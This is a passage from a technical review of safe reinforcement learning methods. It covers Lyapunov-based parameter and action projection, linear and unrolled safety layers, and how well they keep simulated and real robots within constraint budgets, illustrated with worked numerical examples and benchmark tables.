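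As long as the estimated slack isn't negative, the per-state problem still always has a solution, because the current policy passes its own test whatever values the critics give. The condition also remains linear in the action probabilities. The algorithm can therefore always make an update, but the calculation doesn't show whether that update is safe. Distillation adds another error, since the policy network only approximates the probabilities that passed the test. The algorithm also applies the test only to sampled states. In the 2026 revision of their review, Kushwaha and Biron still list the open problem for this class of methods as whether Lyapunov conditions remain valid under function approximation and when the states encountered differ from those in training.

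## Extending the method to continuous control by projection

The grid-world agent chose among four moves, but a robot's motors accept any speed within a range, and its position and heading also vary continuously. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, a 2019 preprint, adapts the Lyapunov method to such problems. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2020) presented the final version at the Conference on Robot Learning as *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*. The paper gives two ways to bring an unsafe update back within the Lyapunov condition. Parameter projection corrects the policy network's weights, and action projection corrects each action just before the robot carries it out.

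### Infinitely many conditions, each an integral

With continuous actions, the policy assigns a probability density to every point in the action space, and the sum over actions in the Lyapunov condition becomes an integral. For a policy network with weights $\theta$, the condition is

$$\int_{\mathcal A}\big(\pi_\theta(a|s)-\pi_B(a|s)\big)\,Q_L(s,a)\,da\;\le\;\epsilon(s)\qquad\text{for every state } s$$

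The integral rarely has a closed form when a neural network computes $Q_L$. There is also one condition for each state, so in a continuous state space a network with finitely many weights must meet infinitely many conditions. The 2018 algorithms handled large state spaces by solving the problem at sampled states and training a network to imitate the solutions. That doesn't help here, because the problem at even a single state now involves infinitely many actions.

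Chow and colleagues therefore switch to policy gradient methods, which estimate how the expected task cost changes with the network's weights and move the weights in the direction that lowers it. They build on PPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). PPO is on-policy, meaning that it learns only from data the current policy has collected. DDPG is off-policy, meaning that it also learns from a replay buffer, which stores data from earlier policies. Its policy network outputs a single action for each state instead of a distribution over actions.

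The auxiliary cost, each state's share of the unused budget, is the same everywhere in these algorithms. With a discount factor $\gamma$, expected visits to all states add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the share is

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\big(d_0-D_{\pi_B}(s_0)\big)$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, a slack of 5 gives each state 0.05. A constant share also simplifies the Lyapunov function, because it adds the same amount at every state and for every action:

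$$Q_L(s,a)=Q_D(s,a)+\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Both projections use only gradients of $Q_L$, and the added constant drops out of any gradient. They can therefore use $Q_D$, the critic for the remaining constraint cost, without the separate estimate of episode length that the 2018 algorithms required.

### Parameter projection

Suppose the baseline network has weights $\theta_B$ and an update would move them to $\theta$. At any one state, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the expected value of $Q_L$ under the new policy by its tangent at $\theta_B$:

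$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[Q_L(s,a)]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_B}[Q_L(s,a)]+(\theta-\theta_B)^{\top}h(s)+O(\|\theta-\theta_B\|^2)$$

where $h(s)$ is the gradient of the left-hand side with respect to $\theta$, taken at $\theta_B$. The integral in the Lyapunov condition is the difference between the two expectations. If the last term is small enough to ignore, the condition becomes

$$(\theta-\theta_B)^{\top}h(s)\le\epsilon\qquad\text{for every state } s$$

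The gradient is an expectation over the baseline's own actions,

$$h(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_B}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big|_{\theta=\theta_B}\,Q_D(s,a)\big]$$

so the algorithm can estimate it from sampled actions without computing an integral. To keep the ignored term small, the objective includes a penalty on large steps, $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(\theta-\theta_B)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_B)$, where $H$ is the curvature of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in CPO.

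There are still infinitely many conditions. One could merge them by requiring the largest value of $(\theta-\theta_B)^{\top}h(s)-\epsilon$ over all states to be at most zero. This is equivalent to the full set, but a maximum isn't differentiable wherever the worst state changes from one to another, and that can make gradient descent unstable. Chow and colleagues instead average over $M$ samples collected with the baseline:

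$$(\theta-\theta_B)^{\top}\bar h\le\epsilon,\qquad \bar h=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}h(s_i)$$

This step comes from trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), the algorithm that CPO extends. TRPO limits the average divergence between two policies, although its theory requires a limit on the maximum.

With a single linear constraint, the update has a closed form. If $g_0$ is the gradient of the task cost, then

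$$\theta-\theta_B=-\frac1\beta H^{-1}\big(g_0+\lambda\bar h\big),\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\;\frac{-\beta\epsilon-\bar h^{\top}H^{-1}g_0}{\bar h^{\top}H^{-1}\bar h}\right)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is zero unless the best step for the task would raise the averaged constraint cost by more than $\epsilon$. Each update recalculates $\lambda$ from scratch, as in the 2018 algorithms.

Dividing the averaged condition by $1-\gamma$ and adding the baseline's cost to both sides gives

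$$D_{\pi_B}(s_0)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}(\theta-\theta_B)^{\top}\bar h\;\le\;d_0$$

This is CPO's linearised constraint, provided the states are sampled from the baseline policy's discounted visitation distribution. CPO uses the cost advantage $A_C$ where this formula uses $Q_D$, but the two differ only by the baseline's value at the state, which doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the gradients agree. Chow and colleagues conclude that CPO without its line search is a special case of parameter projection.

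### What the average lets through

The proof of safety in the finite case relied on the Lyapunov condition at every state. An identity in the paper by Achiam and colleagues, applied here to constraint cost, makes it possible to say exactly what the average gives up. For any new policy $\pi$,

$$D_\pi(s_0)-D_{\pi_B}(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_B}(s,a)\big]$$

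This expectation weights states by how often the new policy visits them. If the expected advantage is at most $\epsilon$ at every state, its average is also at most $\epsilon$, whichever states the new policy visits. The cost then rises by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which equals the slack. A condition averaged over the old policy's visits does not guarantee this bound, because the new policy may visit different states.

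A two-state example shows the problem. A robot is either on open floor, where it starts, or in a doorway. From the floor, it moves to the doorway with probability $q$ and otherwise stays. In the doorway, it drives fast with probability $f$, at a constraint cost of 1, or slowly at no cost, and then returns to the floor. The discount factor is 0.9, so discounted visits to the two states total 10. The baseline has $q=1/9$ and $f=0$, so it incurs no cost. With a budget of 1, the slack is 1 and $\epsilon=0.1$. The proposed update sets $q=1$ and $f=1$.

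| | Share of visits, baseline | Rise in expected constraint cost | Limit per state | Share of visits, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 91% | 0 | 0.1 | 53% |
| Doorway | 9% | 1 | 0.1 | 47% |

On the open floor, heading for the doorway appears harmless because the baseline always drives through it slowly. The average rise over the baseline's visits is 0.09, below the limit of 0.1, so the update passes. But the rise in the doorway is ten times the limit, and the new policy spends nearly half its time there. Its true cost is 4.7, almost five times the budget. If the condition had applied at each state separately, $q$ could still have reached 1, but $f$ could not have exceeded 0.1, so the cost would have been at most 0.47.

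None of this error comes from the Taylor expansion, since the expected costs at each state are linear in $q$ and $f$. In practice, the penalty on large steps would block such a drastic update. Smaller steps also reduce the error quickly, because it is the product of the change in doorway visits and the change in driving there. Halving both changes cuts the error to roughly a quarter. Parameter projection therefore depends on small steps, as CPO does.

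### Action projection

Action projection enforces the condition at every state the robot visits by adding a final stage, called a safety layer, to the policy network. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues had introduced the safety layer in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) for quantities that must stay below a limit at the next time step, such as the temperature in a data centre. They trained a model in advance to predict how the next reading depends on the action, and replaced any action that would break the limit with the nearest one that would not. Their method suits systems in which changing one or a few actions is enough to avoid a violation. Chow and colleagues replaced the one-step limit with the Lyapunov condition, so that their safety layer also accounts for costs that arise much later.

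For a policy that outputs a single action, the integral disappears. Let $a_\theta$ be the action that the new network proposes in state $s$, and $a_B$ the action that the baseline would take. The layer looks for

$$\min_a\;\tfrac12\|a-a_\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_L(s,a)-Q_L(s,a_B)\le\epsilon$$

Solving this exactly would mean searching through a neural network's outputs at every time step. The layer instead replaces $Q_L$ by its tangent at the baseline action:

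$$(a-a_B)^{\top}g\le\epsilon,\qquad g=\nabla_a Q_D(s,a)\big|_{a=a_B}$$

A flat boundary now separates permitted actions from forbidden ones. If the proposed action is on the permitted side, the layer leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the nearest permitted action is on the boundary, and a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ finds it. Setting the derivative of $\tfrac12\|a-a_\theta\|^2+\lambda\big((a-a_B)^{\top}g-\epsilon\big)$ to zero gives $a=a_\theta-\lambda g$. Substituting this into $(a-a_B)^{\top}g=\epsilon$ then gives $\lambda$, and the complete solution is

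$$a^*=a_\theta-\lambda^* g,\qquad \lambda^*=\max\left(0,\;\frac{g^{\top}(a_\theta-a_B)-\epsilon}{g^{\top}g}\right)$$

Suppose the baseline would drive at 0.5 m/s without turning, and the new network proposes 1.0 m/s with a turn of 0.4 radians per second. With $g=(2,1)$ and $\epsilon=0.4$, the proposal raises the estimated constraint cost by $2\times0.5+1\times0.4=1.4$, which exceeds $\epsilon$ by 1.0. Since $g^{\top}g=5$, the multiplier is $1.0/5=0.2$, and the corrected action is 0.6 m/s with a turn of 0.2 radians per second, which raises the estimated cost by exactly 0.4.

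The preprint has a plus sign where this formula has a minus. With the plus, the example would give 1.4 m/s and a turn of 0.6, for an estimated rise of 2.4, so the excess over the limit would double from 1.0 to 2.0. The plus sign doubles the excess whenever the layer intervenes. The final version has the minus sign, as does the closed form that Dalal and colleagues gave earlier for their own layer. Anyone who programs the formula from the preprint needs to correct the sign first.

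The final version also adds a mixing weight $\eta(s)$ between 0 and 1, because the tangent is accurate only near $a_B$. The layer then minimises a weighted sum of the squared distances to the proposed action and to the baseline action, and the solution becomes

$$a^*=(1-\eta)\,a_\theta+\eta\,a_B-\lambda^* g,\qquad \lambda^*=\max\left(0,\;\frac{(1-\eta)\,g^{\top}(a_\theta-a_B)-\epsilon}{g^{\top}g}\right)$$

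A larger $\eta$ keeps the action closer to the baseline even when the proposal was safe, so it slows harmless improvements as well as dangerous ones.

The closed form covers only one constraint. With several, the layer needs a numerical quadratic programme solver, unless at most one constraint is active at a time. The derivation also assumes a deterministic policy, while the experiments used Gaussian policies, which add random noise to a mean action. In the preprint, Chow and colleagues suggest that the layer could correct both the mean and the spread. In the final version, they fix the spread and leave the general case to future work. Correcting only the mean is reasonable as long as $Q_L$ is close to linear in the action, because the condition concerns an expectation, and noise that is symmetric around the mean then cancels out.

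### When the policy is already over budget

Neither projection corrects for errors in the critics. In the preprint's abstract, Chow and colleagues describe guaranteeing that every update nearly satisfies the constraint. In the final version, they changed "guaranteeing" to "enforcing" in the abstract, and they say in the body that their algorithms "have no provable safety guarantee" because they do not account for approximation errors.

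A bad update can push the policy over budget, which makes the slack negative. The closed form still gives an action, but that action may not be sensible. If $\eta$ is zero and the network proposes the baseline action, the layer must make that action safer by $|\epsilon|$, which takes a correction of length $|\epsilon|/\|g\|$. Where the critic is nearly flat, $\|g\|$ is tiny, so the correction is very large.

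For this situation Chow and colleagues provide a safeguard like CPO's, an update that only reduces the constraint cost:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha_{sg}\nabla_\theta D_{\pi_\theta}(s_0)\big|_{\theta=\theta_k}$$

A large step size $\alpha_{sg}$ speeds recovery but may leave the policy too cautious. With several constraints, the algorithm can work on the one with the worst violation. It can also tighten the budget in advance to $d_0(1-\delta)$, which leaves a margin for small errors below the real limit.

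The safety argument carries over from one update to the next only if the next baseline is the policy that includes the safety layer, because the network's uncorrected proposals may exceed the budget. Chow and colleagues write the baseline as $\pi_{\theta_k}$ in their pseudo-code and do not specify whether it includes the layer.

### The case for projection over CPO

Chow and colleagues claim two main advantages over CPO. One is that their method can reuse old data. CPO builds on TRPO, so it combines easily only with on-policy methods such as PPO, which discard their data after each update. The projections also work with DDPG, which stores past experience in a replay buffer, and a robot that can reuse its experience needs fewer hours of driving.

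Action projection also allows end-to-end training. Gradients can't pass through CPO's iterative solver and line search, but projection is a short formula that is differentiable almost everywhere, so it can be a layer in the policy network. In principle, the network then learns which proposed actions the projection will leave unchanged.

They also argue that action projection makes less conservative updates than parameter projection. Judging from the formulas, this may be because parameter projection uses a single $\lambda$ for the whole update, so a danger in the doorway also limits changes on the open floor. Action projection computes a separate $\lambda^*$ in each state and leaves the action unchanged where there is no danger.

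### Four simulated tasks

Chow and colleagues tested both projections in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. HalfCheetah-Safe rewards a two-legged robot for running but sets a speed limit. The other three tasks come from the 2017 CPO paper. In Point-Circle, a point mass earns reward for following a circle of radius 15 but must stay within a narrow strip. In Point-Gather and Ant-Gather, a point mass and a four-legged robot collect apples and try to avoid bombs.

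| Task | Constraint cost | Longest episode | Budget with DDPG | Budget with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | 1 per step at a speed above 1 | 200 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | 1 per step with horizontal position beyond ±2.5 | 65 steps | 7 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | 1 per bomb collected | 15 steps | 4 | 2 |
| Ant-Gather | 1 per bomb collected | 500 steps | 10 | 5 |

These budgets are loose. The cheetah may break its speed limit in a quarter of its steps. Each Ant-Gather episode starts with eight bombs, so the robot can't exceed a budget of ten unless the simulator replaces bombs or counts some more than once. The paper doesn't specify whether it does either. Both gathering tasks also deduct reward for each bomb, so even an unconstrained agent has a reason to avoid bombs.

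The comparison included unconstrained DDPG and PPO, and Lagrangian versions of both with a starting multiplier chosen by grid search. Chow and colleagues used their own PPO version of parameter projection in place of the original CPO. Their version omits the line search, and they chose it arguing that it avoids extra computation and is easier to compare fairly with the other methods. The results therefore compare action projection with a simplified CPO, and are weaker evidence about how it compares with CPO itself.

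Each learning curve is an average over ten random seeds. The Lyapunov-based algorithms quickly brought the constraint cost below the budget and reached reasonable returns, while the unconstrained algorithms exceeded it and the Lagrangian ones fluctuated around it. The details varied by task:

- On Point-Circle with DDPG, the Lagrangian method earned much more reward than the projections but broke the constraint more often. With PPO the methods performed about equally well.
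- On the other three tasks with DDPG, the Lagrangian method earned much less than at least one of the projections.
- On those three tasks with PPO, it exceeded the budget during training and the projections did not.

In many cases action projection learned faster than parameter projection and violated the constraint less. Chow and colleagues take this as support for their view that action projection makes less conservative updates. However, their pseudo-code for parameter projection also ends by passing actions through the safety layer. If the experiments followed the pseudo-code, the curves labelled as parameter projection show the combined effect of both corrections.

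By reusing old data, DDPG learned faster than PPO on every task except Point-Circle, but PPO satisfied the constraint better, and in the gathering tasks it ran with half the budget. Chow and colleagues attribute DDPG's weaker constraint satisfaction to covariate shift. The replay buffer holds states that earlier policies visited, which differ from the states where the current policy needs accurate estimates.

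For each algorithm, the researchers searched over learning rates, batch sizes, the penalty on large steps, and whether to use the safeguard. They reported the best setting, judged by return together with some degree of constraint satisfaction. This treats the algorithms equally, but finding a setting that is safe during training takes many training runs. Failed runs do no harm in a simulator, but on a real robot they would be the accidents the method is supposed to prevent.

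### Robot navigation

In the last experiment, a wheeled robot without a map had to reach a goal outside its field of view. It observed its position and velocity relative to the goal, along with 64 distance readings from a laser scanner that covered 220 degrees and reached 5 metres. Its actions set its forward and turning speeds. The robot trained in a simulator that added random noise to its observations and actions, and each episode lasted up to 100 steps at five steps per second.

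The constraint limited the total impact of collisions. A limit on the total, as opposed to a limit at each step, allows the robot to brush lightly against a wall while still preventing it from ramming one. The constraint cost for a step was

$$C=\frac{\|\dot g\|\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{obstacle within the impact radius}\}}{T}$$

where $\dot g$ is here the velocity relative to the goal and $T=100$ is the number of steps. Chow and colleagues call the total an impact energy, but it grows in proportion to speed, whereas kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. Doubling the speed of a collision quadruples its energy and only doubles this cost, so the constraint is too lenient on the fastest collisions. The threshold is puzzling as well. They set $d_0=100$, but a sum of 100 terms that are each divided by 100 can't exceed the largest single value of $\|\dot g\|$, which for a robot with a top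 speed of 7 km/h should be far below 100. The published curves presumably use a different scale.

An episode counted as a success if the robot reached the goal before using up the collision budget. Over 100 test episodes, both projections succeeded more often than the other methods. The unconstrained robot often got closer to the goal but collided too much, and the Lagrangian results were more variable. But every method, including both projections, settled at an average constraint cost above the threshold. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and randomness, and suggest that the threshold may have been too strict. In the preprint, they also say that satisfying a constraint in the real world usually takes much more data than maximising return.

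This result is serious because the method's safety argument starts from a baseline within the budget. The navigation experiment is therefore evidence that the projections reduce collisions compared with the alternatives, but not that they can keep a robot within a given limit.

Both projections still outperformed the unconstrained and Lagrangian methods in a new building, and kept the constraint cost lower. The training map measured 22 by 18 metres, with goals 5 to 10 metres away. The test map measured 60 by 47 metres, with goals up to 15 metres away, and every method succeeded less often there as the distance to the goal grew.

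Finally, Chow and colleagues tested the policy trained with DDPG and action projection on a real 150-kilogram Fetch robot. It drove 500 metres in total through an office with narrow corridors, completing 12 tasks five times each, and avoided both fixed obstacles and people who walked into its path. When it couldn't find a clear way through, it sometimes stopped instead of squeezing past an obstacle. It also wobbled in a way it hadn't in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor. They ran no other method on the robot, so the test doesn't show how the methods compare on hardware. They also tested only the finished policy, so the test doesn't show whether the method is safe during training.

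## What a linear safety layer misses when the cost is curved

Action projection needs only a few multiplications per action because it treats the estimated constraint cost as linear in the action. Chow and colleagues took this simplification from the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. An agent with that layer never broke a constraint in four simulated tasks, but those tasks suited a linear model. When the cost is nonlinear in the action, the layer can allow an action whose cost is many times the limit, and in some later tests agents were hardly safer with the layer than without it.

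### A linear model learned from random actions

Dalal and colleagues call the quantity to be limited the safety signal, $\bar c$, and write its limit as $C$. They predict its next value by

$$\bar c(s')\approx \bar c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a$$

A neural network computes $g$ from the state, so the signal's sensitivity to the action can vary with the state in any way, but the predicted signal is always linear in the action. The training data come from 1,000 episodes of random actions, and a least-squares fit matches the predicted readings to the observed ones. A network with one hidden layer of ten neurons was enough for all four tasks.

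For a proposed action $\mu$, the correction has the same form as in action projection, but the limit applies to the next reading:

$$a^*=\mu-\lambda^* g,\qquad \lambda^*=\max\left(0,\;\frac{g^{\top}\mu+\bar c(s)-C}{g^{\top}g}\right)$$

The formula requires that only one limit be active at a time. Dalal and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable because a robot avoiding obstacles usually has a single nearest obstacle.

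"Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces" describes an earlier attempt that used a general network with both the state and the action as input, and gradient descent to find a safe action near the proposed one. This corrected unsafe actions, but the paper gives four reasons for preferring the linear model. Gradient descent at every time step takes a lot of computation. It can also be slow and unstable, because the cost may be far more sensitive to one part of the action than to another. The problem is no longer convex, so the search may stop at a local minimum. Finally, every constraint adds a penalty weight to tune. The linear model has one global solution and takes three lines of code.

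In two of the test tasks, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that chases a target inside a unit interval or cube. In the other two, it fires a spaceship's thrusters to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. The researchers ran each task with ten random seeds and counted no violations with the layer, while DDPG often hit the boundaries, with or without a penalty for going near them. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target, because hitting a wall ended the other agents' episodes too early.

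The violation count excludes the random episodes used to train the model, each of which ended if the agent broke a constraint. The tasks also have simple geometry. A ball's next position is almost linear in the velocity the agent sets, and its distance from a flat wall is linear in its position. The spaceship is harder to model because the formula has no constant term, so when the thrusters are off, the formula predicts no change in the reading even if the ship is coasting towards a wall. A safety margin has to absorb that error, and in the 1-unit-wide corridor, the layer starts to intervene 0.05 units from the wall.

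When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, instead of drawing a new one at every step, the linear model predicted more accurately but the safety layer performed worse. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents the linear model as a way to turn a limit on the next state into a limit on the action.

### Linear in the weights, the action or the dynamics

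Linearisation can refer to several approximations, and evidence that one is accurate doesn't show that the others are. CPO and parameter projection treat the expected cost as linear in the policy network's weights, so their error depends on how far an update moves the weights. A safety layer treats the cost as linear in the action, so its error depends on how far the action is from the point where the approximation is accurate. Control engineers also linearise dynamics, for instance by replacing the sine of a pendulum's angle with the angle itself. That error depends on how far the pendulum swings, even if the policy update is small.

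A linear safety layer models the dynamics and the cost together, because the action affects the next cost value through the next state. Curvature in either one can make the linear model inaccurate. For example, the cost may depend on a stopping distance that grows with the square of the speed, or the motion may depend on the sine of the heading.

Over one short step of a smooth system, both effects are often small. The linear approximation is less plausible for $Q_L$, which Chow and colleagues use instead of the one-step limit, because $Q_L$ accounts for all future steps. A slight change in steering can determine whether the robot clears a corner or hits it, so the long-run cost can curve sharply even where a single step is nearly linear.

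### How the error grows

Let $r=\|a-a_B\|$ be the distance between the robot's action and the baseline action, and let $M$ be the largest second derivative of $Q_L$, in any direction, between the two. Taylor's theorem gives

$$Q_L(s,a)-Q_L(s,a_B)\;\le\;g^{\top}(a-a_B)+\tfrac12 M r^2$$

The layer keeps the first term on the right at or below the allowance $\epsilon$ but omits the second, so the true rise in cost can reach $\epsilon+\eta$, where the excess $\eta$ is $\tfrac12Mr^2$. Doubling the distance from the baseline quadruples the excess. Where the cost curves downwards, the tangent overestimates it, and the layer blocks actions that would have been safe.

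Like the critic errors in the finite case, an excess of $\eta$ at every state adds up. With a discount factor, the bound on the total becomes

$$D_\pi(s_0)\;\le\;d_0+\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

A designer willing to tolerate a given $\eta$ could keep every action within $\sqrt{2\eta/M}$ of the baseline, but this requires a reliable bound on $M$, which a learned critic doesn't provide.

### A worked example

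Suppose the action is a single number $a$, how much faster the robot drives than the baseline, and the true rise in constraint cost is $0.1a+2a^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a slack of 5, the allowance is 0.05. The slope at $a=0$ is 0.1, so the layer accepts any action with $0.1a\le0.05$, or $a\le0.5$. The true rise at $a=0.5$ is $0.05+0.5=0.55$, eleven times the allowance. The true limit, where $0.1a+2a^2=0.05$, is about $a=0.135$.

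Suppose that the same curve applies in every state and that driving faster affects only the cost of the current step. An agent that always drives at $a=0.5$ then adds 55 to its expected total cost, although it had only 5 to spare. At the next update, the layer takes a new tangent at $a=0.5$, where the slope is 2.1, and lowers the speed. But the curve flattens at lower speeds, so the cost falls by less than the tangent predicts. The table shows the updates for an agent whose network always proposes more speed than the layer allows, and for one whose speed can change by at most 0.1 per update.

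| Update | Speed, layer alone | Added total cost (slack 5) | Speed, change limited to 0.1 | Added total cost (slack 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 55 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 16.3 | 0.14 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 7.0 | 0.135 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 5.1 | 0.135 | 5.0 |

The layer is in effect using Newton's method to solve for the safe speed. When the cost curve bends upwards, Newton's method approaches that speed from the unsafe side, so the agent settles near it, but every policy along the way exceeds the budget.

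Dalal and colleagues fit a line to random actions instead of taking a tangent, but this doesn't remove the error. For actions drawn evenly from −1 to 1, the best line through zero has the same slope as the tangent, 0.1, because the curved part of the cost is equal at $a$ and $-a$ and cancels out of the fit. If the actions came only from the range 0 to 1, the slope would be 1.6 and the layer would stop the robot at $a=0.03$, less than a quarter of the safe increase in speed. The range of the random actions therefore determines whether the layer allows unsafe actions or blocks safe ones.

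### When the tangent is flat

The problem is worse when the baseline action is already the safest one. For example, if a robot's baseline drives it straight down the middle of a corridor, steering either left or right raises the constraint cost, so the slope of the cost at the baseline action is zero. The layer's condition becomes $0\le\epsilon$, which holds for every action. If the true rise is $2a^2$, the safe limit is about 0.16, but the layer allows a full turn of $a=1$, which raises the cost by 2, or 40 times the allowance.

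This can easily happen, because a designer who wants safety from the first update will start with the most cautious policy available, as Chow and colleagues did in their first grid experiments. In a continuous problem, this kind of policy picks the action with the lowest expected constraint cost at each state, and the slope is zero wherever that action lies inside the permitted range. The slope can be positive if the safest action is at the edge of the range, as when the robot stands still and can't reverse.

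A learned critic's slope is rarely exactly zero, but a small slope hardly helps. With a slope of 0.01 and an allowance of 0.05, the layer permits actions up to $a=5$, five times the maximum if actions stop at 1. The sign of such a small slope may also come from training error, so the layer could forbid a left turn and permit an equally dangerous right turn.

### The case for small steps

The usual reply is that steps should be smaller than the one from 0 to 0.5. *CSPO* (2026), which describes a method for bringing a policy back within its budget, gives the standard argument for updates to the network's weights. If an update has size at most $\varepsilon$, its first-order effect on the cost is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the approximation error to $\varepsilon^2$. Making the update ten times smaller therefore makes the first-order effect ten times smaller and the error a hundred times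 smaller. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compared predicted with actual changes and reports that this kind of approximation predicted improvements in cost accurately.

Both results concern the weights. A trust region also limits how far actions move, but only on average over the states the policy visits. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread $\sigma$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence at one state is $\|\Delta\mu\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the change in the mean action. A trust region of 0.01 permits a typical change of $0.14\sigma$, or 0.07 if $\sigma=0.5$, which is well within the safe limit in the worked example. But an update within the same trust region could also leave the mean action unchanged in 99% of visited states and move it by 0.7 in the remaining 1%, and these rarely visited states may well be the dangerous ones.

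Small steps can also make the layer redundant at first. In the worked example, the first tangent triggers no correction below $a=0.5$, but actions are unsafe from 0.135 upwards. If the step limit keeps the robot below 0.135, it makes the robot safe without any correction from the layer. The layer becomes useful at later updates, when it takes its tangent closer to the true limit.

The linear correction is fast as well as differentiable. In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (AAAI 2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that choosing an action took 0.5 milliseconds without a safety layer, 0.8 with a linear one, and 2.5 with a correction that followed the curve. At 2.5 milliseconds, a robot could still choose 400 actions per second, so speed is a weak reason to accept the linear error on a robot that acts 50 times per second.

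### Correcting an action by repeated gradient steps

The slower correction is the Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It comes close to the alternative that Dalal and colleagues had tried and rejected. In the first of its two stages, the policy network learns to avoid actions whose estimated future constraint cost $Q_C$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$, by minimising

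$$\mathbb{E}\big[-Q(s,\pi(s))+\kappa\,\max\{0,\;Q_C(s,\pi(s))-\delta\}\big]$$

with a fixed penalty weight of $\kappa=5$. In the second stage, the layer takes the network's proposal $a_0$ and moves it downhill on the cost critic until the estimate falls below the threshold or 20 steps have passed:

$$a_{k+1}=a_k-\frac{\alpha}{Z_k}\,\nabla_a\big[Q_C(s,a_k)-\delta\big]^+$$

Here $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative values with zero, and $Z_k$ is the largest component of the gradient. Each component of the action can therefore change by at most $\alpha=0.05$ in one step and by at most 1 in total.

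The layer recalculates the gradient after each step, so it follows the cost curve. In the worked example, it would lower a proposed action of 0.5 in steps of 0.05 until the rise in cost was within the allowance, stopping after eight steps at $a=0.10$, slightly below the true limit. A flat spot at the baseline action doesn't affect the search, because the search begins at the proposed action.

Zhang and colleagues caution that the steps do not always converge to the best permitted action, or even to a local optimum. On a cost surface with several valleys, the search can stop at the bottom of one where the cost is still above the threshold. They argue that the method works well if it starts close to a good solution, which the first stage is meant to provide.

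The experiments compared USL with four other methods on six simulated tasks, using five random seeds. The first was the linear Safety Layer. The second was Recovery RL, which hands control to a separate recovery policy when a critic predicts danger. The other two were an off-policy Lagrangian method and Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), a Lagrangian method in which a network computes a separate multiplier for each state. TD3, an improved version of DDPG, was the unconstrained reference. The table gives the percentage of time steps with a violation in tests after training.

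| Task | TD3, no constraint | Safety Layer | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | FAC | USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 15.1 | 27.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| Drone following a circle | 48.4 | 18.8 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Point robot avoiding hazards | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
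| Driving in traffic | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

USL had the lowest violation rate on five tasks and came second to FAC on driving. The linear layer reduced violations by 87% on the speed-limit task but by only 4% for the point robot. For the cube task, the published table has identical entries for the Safety Layer and the Lagrangian method, including the margin of error, so one of them may be a copying mistake. USL sometimes greatly reduced the return. The point robot's return was 6.4 with USL, compared with 13.6 for the linear layer and 13.7 without constraints.

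USL still violated constraints during training, though Zhang and colleagues had not aimed for zero violations there. USL's violation rate over all of training ranged from 0.6% of steps on the speed-limit task to 5.4% on the drone task. The linear layer's rate on the drone task was 39.4%, slightly below the unconstrained agent's 42.2%.

### How much of the failure is due to curvature

Zhang and colleagues attribute the linear layer's poor results to errors in the linear approximation and to a correction that accounts for only the next step. The comparison with USL can't separate these two effects, because USL both uses a curved model and looks further ahead.

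The costs were also unsuited to the linear layer. In every task, the cost was 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, whereas Dalal and colleagues had designed their layer for continuous signals such as distance. A cost of 0 or 1 gives no warning as the robot approaches a hazard, and a straight line fits the jump from 0 to 1 badly. Zhang and colleagues chose this cost to avoid designing a signal by hand for each task. Their results are therefore better evidence of how the layer performs without a continuous signal than with one.

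A test of USL's separate stages also complicates the explanation. On the speed-limit task, gradient correction applied to an ordinary policy's proposals, without USL's first stage, had a violation rate of 38.9%, about three times that of the linear layer, even though the correction follows the curve. The first stage alone brought the rate down to 5.1%, and the two together to 0.6%. For the drone, gradient correction alone reached 0.6%, though with a lower return. The correction seems to work when the proposals are already close to safe, and an ordinary policy on the speed-limit task is far from safe.

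The benchmark *GUARD* compared the linear layer and USL more closely, on a task in which various robots must reach goals while avoiding eight hazards. The linear layer was very effective for a drone and a three-joint arm but led to much higher costs on a four-legged robot. *GUARD* attributes this to the four-legged robot's highly nonlinear dynamics and recommends linearisation for simple, low-dimensional robots.

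The number of joints can't be the whole explanation, because the linear layer prevented most violations in the speed-limit task, which also used a four-legged robot. A likely reason for the difference is that joint torque affects speed almost at once but takes many steps to move the robot's body away from a hazard. If so, the layer's short-sightedness accounts for some of the failure that *GUARD* attributes to curvature.

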